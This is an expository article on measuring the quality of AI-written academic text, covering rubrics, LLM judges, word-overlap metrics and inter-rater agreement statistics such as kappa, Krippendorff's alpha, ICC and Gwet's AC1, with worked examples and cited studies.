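# Measuring the quality of AI-written academic text: rubrics, agreement between graders, and what the scores show

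## What is being scored, and what a score is supposed to mean

A content quality score is a number that sums up how good a text is, based on qualities such as clarity, organisation, relevance and argument. Examiners have long given such scores to student essays, and scientific conferences ask reviewers for them when choosing papers. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write academic prose, and researchers score it to compare models with each other or with human writers. A 4 out of 5 can mean different things in different studies, depending on what the grader read and which question the grader answered.

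### The texts and their graders

Abstracts, at some 250 words, are among the shortest texts that evaluators score. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) each write new abstracts for 15 published urology papers, working from the body of each paper. Eight urologists then rated all 60 abstracts, human and AI, without knowing which was which. Introductions are longer and have to make a case for the research. In *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing*, Garg, Shaik and colleagues (2025) gave five models the title, abstract and related literature of 3,900 machine-learning papers and compared the resulting introductions with the published ones. Literature surveys cover a whole field, so graders look mainly at how completely they cover it.

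Research proposals describe work that nobody has done yet, so graders have to guess how well it would turn out. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers scored AI proposals alongside real papers from 2026 without knowing the source of either. They rated feasibility and expected success as well as the usual conference criteria, because an idea can look original and still fail in execution. Some systems write long research reports that answer a question from many web sources, and a few produce full papers. The AI Scientist, the system behind *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), generates an idea, runs experiments and writes the manuscript.

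A single score for a full paper covers both the writing and the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports reviews of two papers produced by AI agents. The reviewers, who had written the two original papers, used a conference scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Both reviewers objected to poorly motivated experiments and to the prose, which one of them called "dense and heavily hedged". The scores don't show how much each fault lowered them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) partly avoids this problem by asking scientists two separate questions about each of three anonymised AI follow-ups to a paper of their own: whether it meets the direction set for the follow-up, and whether it comes anywhere near the original's scientific standard.

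These graders are subject experts. Other studies hire paid raters, who are easier to find but may not know the field, and a few use ordinary peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* reports that the AI Scientist's developers sent three of its manuscripts to blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They had first picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the reviewers' scores describe selected papers, not the system's typical output.

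Software can also grade writing. Grammar checkers count errors, and readability formulas estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. Automated essay scorers, an older technology, are trained to reproduce marks given by people. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) ran several kinds of scorer, all trained only on human essays, on 18,460 essays by people and by GPT models. Scorers built on pretrained language models gave the GPT essays 10–15% higher marks on average, while older designs gave the human essays much higher marks, so which group ranked higher depended on the scorer. Most recent evaluations instead use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts.

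### Construct, reliability and validity

The terms for discussing what a score means come from psychological and educational testing. A *construct* is the quality that a score is supposed to measure, such as clarity or scientific merit. Graders can't measure a construct directly, as they can count words, so they estimate it with a score. *Reliability* is how consistent the scores are when the same text is scored again, by a second grader or by the same grader on another day. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports people's interpretation of the score.

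Suppose two graders score ten abstracts from 1 to 5, and the construct is how faithfully each abstract reports what its study found. The graders have only the abstracts. Without the papers to check against, both of them go by how polished the English is. A third person then reads all ten papers and scores the abstracts for faithfulness. The numbers are invented:

| Abstract | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
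|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grader 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness to the study | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The two graders agree perfectly, by any formula, but the correlation between their scores and the abstracts' faithfulness is zero. Abstract A misreports its study in beautiful prose, while abstract J is accurate but clumsy. Adding ten more graders who score the same way would produce the same scores.

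Agreement between graders cannot reveal a bias they share, and classical test theory shows why. In this theory, an observed score is X = T + E, where T is the part that recurs whenever the scoring is repeated and E is random error. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Theorists call T the "true score", but it can include things other than the quality the score is supposed to measure. If both graders favor polished English, that preference recurs each time and so counts as part of T. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to LLM judges, separates random from systematic errors for a similar reason. Averaging many scores reduces random error but does not reduce a shared bias.

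Poor reliability limits validity. Under the assumptions of classical test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 caps the correlation at 0.70. Some studies don't provide the data needed to estimate reliability. Garg and colleagues rated 80 AI introductions themselves, but only one rater scored each paper, so there is no way to tell whether a second rater would have agreed.

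Something close to the invented example has happened in practice. Zhilisbayeva, Shokrpour and Parvizi (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing*, compared 23 published medical abstracts with abstracts on the same topics that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 had written in May 2024. After a joint calibration session, three experienced reviewers, blind to the source, scored each abstract from 0 to 2 on six criteria. The median accuracy score was 2 in all three groups, with no significant difference (p = 0.392). But the models had seen only the articles' titles, so any results in their abstracts could not have come from the studies. According to the paper, accuracy meant agreement with the published article for the human abstracts, but internal coherence and no gross conflict with general medical knowledge for the AI abstracts. An invented finding could therefore earn full marks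 if it was plausible. The models are old, but the problem would remain with newer ones and would probably be worse, since better models invent more plausible results.

Hack and colleagues closed this gap by giving the models the full text of each paper without its title or authors. Differences in rating then had to come from the writing and from what each abstract reported. With this design, the AI abstracts were rated no better than the human ones, and only GPT-5.5's were rated worse. The two studies used different models and different fields, so the design may not explain all of the difference in their results.

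The word "clarity" can cover more than one construct. The reviewers in the medical study gave AI abstracts a median clarity score of 2 and human abstracts a 1. *Comparative analysis of text readability and writing styles* applied readability formulas to 300 other abstracts and found the AI ones harder to read. Their median Flesch Reading Ease score was 11.5, compared with 17.0 for the human abstracts, and lower scores mean harder text. Both findings can be correct, because a rater may well call an abstract clear if it is explicit and well ordered, even when its words and sentences are long.

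Psychologists have developed several ways to collect evidence about validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies them to tests of language models. Face validity means only that a test looks right at first. Content validity means that a score covers all of what it is supposed to measure, so a faithfulness score that ignores the results section of an abstract lacks it. A score has convergent validity if it rises and falls with other measures of the same quality. The faithfulness column in the table is a test of this, and the two graders fail it. A score has discriminant validity if it does not simply follow measures of something else, such as polish. It has criterion validity if it matches an outside standard, such as a conference's decisions.

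### Word overlap and why evaluators gave it up

For years, the usual automatic score for generated text measured its similarity to a reference, a text that a person had written for the same purpose. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for judging summaries, counts shared words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-1 as the share of the reference's words that also occur in the generated text. ROUGE-L takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. A common variant combines this score with precision, the share of the generated text that matches the reference, so that padding does not help.

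If the reference is "the drug reduced pain in older patients", the sentence "the drug reduced mortality in older patients" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.86 because it matches six of the seven words in order, although it reports a different finding. "Elderly people felt less pain after treatment" gets 0.14 because only "pain" matches. BERTScore, from 2019, partly addresses this by giving credit for similar words, such as "elderly" and "older". It uses a language model to turn each word or word fragment into a vector that reflects its context. For each vector in the reference, it finds the most similar vector in the generated text, then averages these similarities.

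Both measures assume that a good text resembles the reference. This is reasonable for a short translation but not for an introduction or a review. Garg and colleagues note that one paper "admits many valid renderings" of its introduction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI peer review, used BERTScore to compare human reviews with one another and found scores of only about 12 to 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. A system that wrote exactly like a human reviewer would therefore score low when compared with another human's review.

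When evaluators use such measures anyway, an unrevised paragraph can outscore a revised one. In *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025) had six models revise 258 paragraphs from scientific articles, following two different instructions for each. The article authors' own revisions served as references. The original paragraphs, left unchanged, scored higher than the revisions from all six models, with a ROUGE-L of 78.3 against 69.5 for the best model and a BERTScore of 95.95 against 94.80. Authors usually keep most of their wording when they revise, so the original is already close to the reference.

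Ten researchers also judged a total of 1,548 pairs of revisions, choosing one version or calling a tie. ROUGE-L matched their choice in 41% of cases and BERTScore in 45%, against 33% for random guessing. LLM judges that chose between the two versions reached 56%. The researchers agreed only modestly with each other, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.33 where 1 is perfect, so no automatic measure could have matched them closely. When both revisions followed the instruction but only one was acceptable, the similarity measures did better than the LLM judges, probably because the reference showed what the author had wanted.

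In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten systems write model cards and data cards, the structured documentation that accompanies AI models and datasets, from the research paper alone. On data cards, Mistral-Small-24B had the highest ROUGE-L of the ten (0.270) but one of the lowest quality ratings (3.26 out of 5). Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had a lower ROUGE-L (0.246) and the highest quality rating (4.30). Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Mistral model copying passages word for word, while the Qwen model condensed and rephrased.

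The size of that gap should be treated with caution. The quality ratings are averages over three LLM judges, one of them from the Qwen family, and the winning Qwen model also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which were largely the work of LLMs. Zhang and colleagues also overstate their results when they describe ROUGE-L and quality as inversely correlated. Across the data cards of all ten systems, the correlation is close to zero, at about −0.13. GPT-5-Mini had the lowest ROUGE-L and the second-highest quality, but GPT-5-Nano did badly on both. Even so, a correlation this weak is enough to rule out ROUGE-L for ranking these systems.

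A similar pattern appears in *FirstPass* (2026), where a Llama model's peer reviews got the highest ROUGE-L score (0.164, against 0.154 for the study's own system). The study attributes this to the reviews being short and full of stock phrases. Length cannot explain much of the result, since the Llama reviews averaged about 1,000 words, only about 180 fewer than the runner-up's. Stock phrases, however, would raise the overlap with almost any reference text.

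The measures also change very little when readers see a large improvement. In Garg and colleagues' work on introductions, putting three example introductions into the prompt raised the human rating of one model's consistency from 3.80 to 4.50, but its ROUGE-L rose only from 0.189 to 0.197 and its BERTScore from 0.845 to 0.849. Garg and colleagues keep ROUGE mainly so that others can compare results with older work. Some benchmarks still rely on it. *AcademicEval* (2025), for example, scores titles, abstracts, introductions and related-work sections by BERTScore and ROUGE-L.

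### Rubrics and LLM judges

Most evaluators of open-ended writing now have a grader apply a rubric, a written list of criteria with levels or yes/no conditions. In the rubric that Zhilisbayeva and colleagues used, for instance, an abstract gets 2 for clarity if it expresses its ideas unambiguously, 1 if there is minor ambiguity and 0 if it is hard to understand. The grader can be a person or an LLM judge.

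The Automated Reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* is a typical LLM judge. It prompts o4-mini to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious conference, and supplies the paper and the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The model returns strengths, weaknesses, a provisional decision, numerical scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall score from 1 to 10. It reviews each paper five times, and a further LLM call merges the reviews into one.

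An LLM judge doesn't need a reference text, and having one may not help much. In the text-revision study, the judges' accuracy in choosing between revisions was 0.564 without a reference and 0.563 with one, although *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) cites that study as evidence that judges struggle without a reference.

When an LLM grades the text, its prompt defines what the score measures. *RWGBench* (2026), a benchmark for related-work sections, has an LLM judge give a single score from 1 to 5 for readiness to publish. The prompt directs the judge to coherence, organisation, fluency and academic style. It explicitly excludes whether the citations are correct or complete, which the benchmark measures separately, so a well-written section that cites the wrong papers throughout could get a 5.

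## How agreement between graders is calculated

To measure reliability, researchers have two or more graders score the same texts independently and then calculate how closely the scores match. The same scores can show high agreement on one statistic and very low agreement on another. The right statistic depends on whether the scores are categories or points on a scale, how many graders there are, and whether every grader scored every text.

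### Pass or fail: percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two graders give the same score. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 AI-written abstracts as pass or fail. They both pass 45, both fail another 45, and each pass five that the other fails. Their percent agreement is 90%.

Some of that agreement would occur even if neither grader read anything. Each passes half the abstracts, so two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

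κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. In the example, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 for passes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for fails, or 0.5, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

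Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure that can be used for larger groups, as long as every text has the same number of scores.

### Ordered scales: quadratic-weighted kappa

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That makes sense for unordered categories, but not for a scale from 1 to 5. Here are invented scores from three graders:

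| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Grader B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader C | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Graders B and C each agree exactly with grader A on three out of five texts, and each has a kappa of 0.50 with A. But B's scores are never more than one point away from A's, while C gives the lowest score to the text A rated best and the highest score to the text A rated worst.

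Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. It equals 1 − (observed / expected), where observed is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores for the same text, and expected is the average squared difference across all pairings of one grader's scores with the other's. For graders A and B, these values are 0.4 and 2.8, which gives a kappa of 0.86. For A and C, they are 6.4 and 4.0, which gives −0.60.

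### Many graders and missing scores: Krippendorff's alpha

In larger studies, graders often score only some of the texts. Krippendorff's alpha allows for that, and for any number of graders. It has the same form as weighted kappa, α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. Take five texts and three graders, with some scores missing:

| Text | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
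|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 3 | – |

The calculation excludes text 5 because it has only one score, which leaves ten scores. The average squared difference over all pairs of a text's scores is 0 for texts 1 and 3, and 2/3 for texts 2 and 4. Averaging over the four texts, with each text weighted by its number of scores, gives Do = (3 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.4. De is the average squared difference over all pairs among the ten scores, whichever text they belong to, and equals 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90.

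Alpha depends on how the analyst defines a difference between scores. Treating the five points of the scale as unordered categories, so that a 4 and a 5 differ as much as a 1 and a 5, would lower alpha for these scores to 0.51. If a paper reports alpha without naming the version, readers cannot tell which definition it used.

When two graders assign categories and no scores are missing, alpha is closer to Scott's pi than to Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi is an older statistic that calculates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled pass rate. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes alpha as equivalent to kappa in this case. Alpha and kappa differ noticeably only when one grader is much more lenient than the other.

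### A perfect correlation without agreement

Correlation doesn't measure whether graders give the same scores, though many papers report it as agreement. Suppose grader A gives five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and grader B gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, even though B's score is always two points higher. If the pass mark were 4, A would pass two texts and B would pass four.

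The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take such a gap into account. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts:

ICC = text variance / (text variance + grader variance + residual variance)

In the example, the variance between texts is 2.5. The graders' averages are 3 and 5, which have a variance of 2, and the residual variance is 0. The ICC is therefore 2.5 / (2.5 + 2 + 0) = 0.56. For the same scores, quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.50 and alpha is 0.40. The gap between the graders' averages lowers all three measures but does not affect the correlation.

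With real data the residual is not zero, and software estimates the variances from mean squares: MSR for texts, MSC for graders and MSE for the residual. With n texts and k graders, the formula is:

ICC(2,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n)

In ICC(2,1), the 2 stands for a model in which both the texts and the graders are samples from larger populations, and the 1 means that the figure describes a single grader. As James explains, there are several other versions. ICC(3,1) measures consistency and ignores constant differences between graders, so it would be 1 in the example. Ignoring those differences is reasonable if the same people score every text and only the ranking matters, but misleading if there is a pass mark or if different people grade different texts. The same approach can include more sources of variation, such as the writing task.

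This table summarises which statistic suits which data, largely following James:

| Statistic | Type of score | Number of graders | Missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two at a time | Text drops out |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories | Two | Text drops out |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Usually three or more | Needs equal numbers per text |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Ordered scale | Two | Text drops out |
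| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Two or more | Allowed |
| ICC | Numerical scale | Two or more | Allowed in some models, but not in the formula above |

### When nearly every text passes

Return to the two graders with 100 abstracts, and suppose each now passes 95. They still agree on 90, but they never fail the same one:

| | Both pass | They disagree | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
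|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes 50 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each passes 95 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. For the same percent agreement, kappa tends to be lower when the ratings are split more unevenly between categories. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox.

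Current models rarely write ungrammatical or disorganised prose, so nearly every text passes on criteria such as grammar, clarity and structure. The few that fail tend to be borderline, and graders disagree most about borderline texts. If one grader passes every text and the other fails at least one, kappa is 0, however often they agree.

This happens in published work on other material too. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of a system that tracks AI harms through social media comments. They judged most of it correct, and kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets where one annotator always gave the same answer. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two criteria, though raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. The zero for the criterion with full agreement is a mistake or a software convention,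 because kappa is 1 when raters agree on everything, unless they use only one category, in which case the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is undefined.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001 to address the problem. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this term can never exceed 0.5 with two categories. In the lopsided example it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in psychiatric diagnoses. When two interviewers agreed on nine out of ten patients about whether a particular personality disorder was present, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The paper, which Gwet co-wrote, recommends using AC1, at least alongside kappa.

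AC1 also has a serious weakness. Two graders who read nothing and each passed a random 95% of the texts would agree on about 90.5% of them and have an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.89 of the graders in the example. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" agreement is always derived from a model of how graders would behave and is never observed directly. It cites an argument by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated and does not repair kappa.

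Kappa also has defenders. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who hold that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the subjects are all alike. On this view, a low kappa is correct when almost all the texts are good, because the scores can't separate good from bad.

Kappa and AC1 can move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems looked for debt thresholds in company filings. Changing the rule for which documents counted brought the share of positive answers closer to half. Kappa then rose in all six pairs of systems, by 0.008 to 0.016, while AC1 fell in all six, by 0.004 to 0.009. They moved in opposite directions only because the two statistics estimate chance agreement differently.

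Neither the kappa of −0.05 nor the AC1 of 0.89 is a good summary of the lopsided example. The graders weren't necessarily careless, despite the low kappa, and may not be able to recognise a bad abstract, despite the high AC1. The full table of counts is more useful because it shows that each grader failed five abstracts but they never failed the same one, so there is no evidence that they share an idea of what a bad abstract looks like. A better test would include more weak texts, or use a finer scale that separates adequate texts from excellent ones. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI analysis of court judgments, shows how much the spread of scores matters. Its annotators' quality ratings fell mostly into one category, which makes kappa unstable. Linearly weighted kappa was 0.91 for a measure based on counts, which varied much more.

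### One grader or the average of several

Random errors partly cancel out in an average, so the average of three graders is more reliable than one grader's score. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three specialists score 120 chatbot answers about a rare autoimmune disease. For accuracy, they report an ICC of 0.640 for one specialist and 0.842 for the average of three. The second figure can be calculated from the first, as 3 × 0.640 / (1 + 2 × 0.640) = 0.842, so it adds no evidence that the specialists agreed. Their other four pairs of figures fit the same formula.

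A paper can make reliability look high by reporting only the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for the graders' average score. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, report the ICC both for a single neurosurgeon's scores and for the average of all three. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.250 for a single surgeon and 0.500 for the average. For overall quality, it was 0.524 and 0.768. Reporting only the 0.768 would suggest that surgeons largely agree about quality, when a single surgeon's scores are only moderately reliable.

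With enough graders, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for their average score can be high despite almost any level of disagreement between them. In *Better Together*, raters applied a rubric to written intelligence reports. The ICC for the average was 0.498 with two raters, 0.608 with three and 0.897 with fifteen, although the raters in the larger groups didn't agree with each other any better. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single-grader ICC of 0.25 would rise to 0.90 if the scores of 27 graders were averaged.

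The average figure is appropriate when a study's conclusions are based on averaged scores and anyone repeating the study would use as many graders. The single-grader figure matters when one person will do the grading, or when a study analyses individual ratings. Li and colleagues appear to have analysed individual ratings, since the standard deviations of their safety scores match those of 60 separate ratings per model, not 20 averages. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a study of answers to dental patients, averages three dentists' scores but reports both kinds of ICC. It explains that averaging makes the panel's estimate more stable but does not remove the disagreement among its members.

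A reader who has only R, the ICC for the average of k graders, can calculate r, the ICC for a single grader, with r = R / (k − (k − 1)R). For R = 0.842 and three graders, this gives 0.640. Cronbach's alpha, which often appears next to the ICC, also describes a combined score and ignores constant differences between graders. Li and colleagues report an alpha of 0.859 for accuracy.

### Identical top marks and "reasonable" scores

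A reliability figure can also be high because the graders had little to disagree about. In *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers*, Akhund, Alsaleh and colleagues (2026) put 24 questions to three models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Three specialists rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 3. The ICC for the ratings of Gemini's answers was 1.000, with a confidence interval from 1.000 to 1.000. Akhund and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, meaning the scores bunch at the top of the scale.

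Gemini's average score was 2.96 and its lowest was 2, so all three specialists must have given 23 answers a 3 and one answer a 2. The perfect ICC depends entirely on that one answer. If a single specialist had given it a 3, the ICC would have dropped to 0.50, although 71 of the 72 ratings would be the same. If all three had given it a 3, the ratings would not have varied and the ICC would have been undefined.

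An ICC can also be low because the scores are bunched together. When specialists rated how understandable the answers were, the ICC was 0.947 for GPT-4o but only 0.446 for Gemini. Gemini's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points compared with 11.1 for GPT-4o. With the same amount of grader error and GPT-4o's spread, Gemini's ICC would have been roughly 0.85. Akhund and colleagues link Gemini's low figure to its discursive prose, but most of the gap between the two models comes from the difference in spread rather than from how well the specialists could judge the answers.

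A different problem arises when graders see the score they are supposed to check. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents DualGraph, a system that writes long research reports, and evaluates it with an LLM judge. To test the judge on ten reports, five annotators read its score and reasoning on each of 254 criteria and marked each judgment "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" in 1,238 of 1,270 cases (97.5%), and AC1 was 0.95. Shi and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

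Annotators' approval of a judge's scores is much weaker evidence of agreement than scores they give independently. A person who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may well find a 7 reasonable, and an 8 too if it comes with a fluent explanation. The annotators never gave their own scores, so we can't tell from the study how far those would have been from the judge's. The result makes it unlikely that the judge's scores were often absurd, but the annotators could still have accepted scores that were consistently a point or two too high.

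The AC1 of 0.95 illustrates the prevalence problem. Fleiss' kappa for the same answers, calculated from the published counts, is between about 0.02 and 0.07. The five annotators made 32 objections across 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of those criteria only one of them objected. They hardly agreed on which of the judge's scores were wrong. If they had scored the reports without seeing the judge's scores, weighted kappa or an ICC could have measured their agreement with the judge.

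### "Moderate", "good" and "excellent"

Papers usually describe their reliability figures in words. The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They recommended these divisions as a useful guide but acknowledged that they were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

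Other researchers use different cutoffs. Wongpakaran and colleagues compare three scales for kappa, and a value of 0.78 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's, "good" on Altman's and "excellent" on Fleiss's. Akhund and colleagues would call an ICC of 0.78 "good". *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of a rating tool for hospital pharmacists, uses a scale by Cicchetti on which the same ICC is "excellent". That study rates a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 as only "moderate", since users of alpha commonly want at least 0.80 before they rely on data.

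The labels can mislead even when everyone uses the same scale. Suppose two graders each choose the right category 85% of the time, the categories are equally common and the errors are random. Kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.66 with five, so the label changes from "moderate" to "substantial" although the graders are no more accurate. Labels made for kappa also don't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, but Wongpakaran and colleagues use them for both. For one diagnosis, the same ratings count as "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.752).

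Small samples also make agreement figures imprecise, and James recommends reporting a confidence interval with each one. Akhund and colleagues report an ICC of 0.446 for how understandable Gemini's answers were and label it "poor", but its 95% interval runs from 0.012 to 0.765, which is "poor" to "good" on their scale. How reliable the scores need to be depends on their use. A good deal of random error in each score is acceptable when comparing two models' averages over hundreds of texts, but not when deciding whether a single paper passes.

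## How a rubric turns a text into a number

A rubric can have five parts. The criteria are the qualities to judge, and the levels are the scores a grader can give for each criterion. Descriptions explain what a text at each level looks like, weights set how much each criterion counts, and a combination rule turns the separate scores into one. Two evaluators who agree on the criteria can still rank the same texts differently if they choose different levels, weights or combination rules.

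### Criteria, levels and descriptions

In *SciSage*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) use an LLM judge and several rubrics to test a system that writes literature surveys. Two of the rubrics come from AutoSurvey, an earlier survey-writing system, and have five levels each. For structure, a survey gets 1 if it "lacks logic, with no clear connections between sections". It gets 3 if most of the content is in a sensible order but some transitions are weak or some subsections repeat each other. It gets 5 if the order is as good as it could be, with smooth transitions and no redundancy.

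Descriptions like these give graders a common standard only if the graders can tell neighbouring levels apart. On the relevance rubric, a survey gets a 3 if it is "generally on topic, despite a few unrelated details" and a 4 if it is "mostly on topic" with "infrequent digressions". Careful graders could easily disagree about which description fits a particular survey. The lowest level combines two faults, because it is for content that is "outdated or unrelated" to the field. A survey that stays on topic but covers nothing after 2015 could get a 1 for being outdated or a 5 for being focused.

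### Combining the scores

A holistic score is one overall judgement, like the rating of readiness to publish in RWGBench. It is quick to give, and the grader can consider how a text's faults interact, but readers can't see how much each quality counted. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores each criterion separately, and the scores are combined by a fixed rule. Readers can then see where a text is weak, but someone has to choose the rule.

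That choice can decide which text comes out ahead. Suppose a grader scores two papers from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The numbers are invented:

| | Clarity | Organisation | Relevance | Argument | Plain mean | Mean with argument counted three times | Every score at least 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.25 | 3.83 | Pass |
| Paper B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 | 4.33 | Fail |

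Paper A ranks first by the plain mean. Paper B ranks first if argument counts three times as much as any other criterion. If every score has to reach 3, A passes and B fails on clarity. With a minimum of 4, both fail.

Under either mean, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. An all-must-pass rule doesn't allow this, so it suits requirements that nothing should offset, such as not inventing data. But it makes the result depend on the single lowest score, which may be a grader's mistake. If a rubric has ten criteria and a grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good paper on each, the paper has about a 40% chance of failing overall.

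The geometric mean is a compromise, calculated for four criteria as the fourth root of the product of the scores. One score much worse than the others lowers it more than it lowers the plain mean. Paper A gets 4.16 and paper B 3.76, a wider gap than under the plain mean.

When criteria have equal weights, those whose scores vary more between systems have more influence on the ranking. In the SciSage tests, four survey-writing systems scored between 99 and 100 for relevance, after conversion to a 100-point scale, and between 54 and 78 for critical thinking. In a plain mean of the two, relevance would have almost no effect on the ranking.

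### Checklists and weighted trees

A checklist replaces a few broad criteria with many small conditions. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,593 of them, all written by people, to grade the answers that "deep research" systems give to 101 questions. These systems search the web and write long reports. Each condition has a weight between −5 and 5, and negative weights are for faults. An LLM judge decides whether the report satisfies the condition (1), partially satisfies it (0.5) or does not satisfy it (0). The score is:

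score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Here is how that works for an invented report:

| Condition | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the two main theories | 5 | Satisfied | 5 |
| Explains which theory the evidence favours | 5 | Not satisfied | 0 |
| Cites a recent review of the field | 3 | Partially satisfied | 1.5 |
| Defines its technical terms | 2 | Satisfied | 2 |
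| Reports a result that is false | −4 | Satisfied | −4 |

The points add up to 4.5 and the positive weights to 15, so the score is 0.30.

Sharma and colleagues call conditions with a positive or negative weight of 4 or 5 "mandatory", but the formula only makes them count for more points. If the invented report corrected its false result and cited a good review, it would score 10/15, or 0.67, while still leaving out which theory the evidence favours. The best system in their tests scored 0.68. They note that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or just a lack of polish, so it helps to report the mandatory conditions separately.

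In a checklist with equal weights, the number of items on a subject acts as a hidden weight. If an evaluator writes ten items about a paper's methods and one about its argument, the methods count ten times as much. A weighted tree avoids this. The best-known example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), which graded AI agents on rebuilding the code and results of 20 machine-learning papers. The rubric for each paper starts with its main contributions and divides them into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves.

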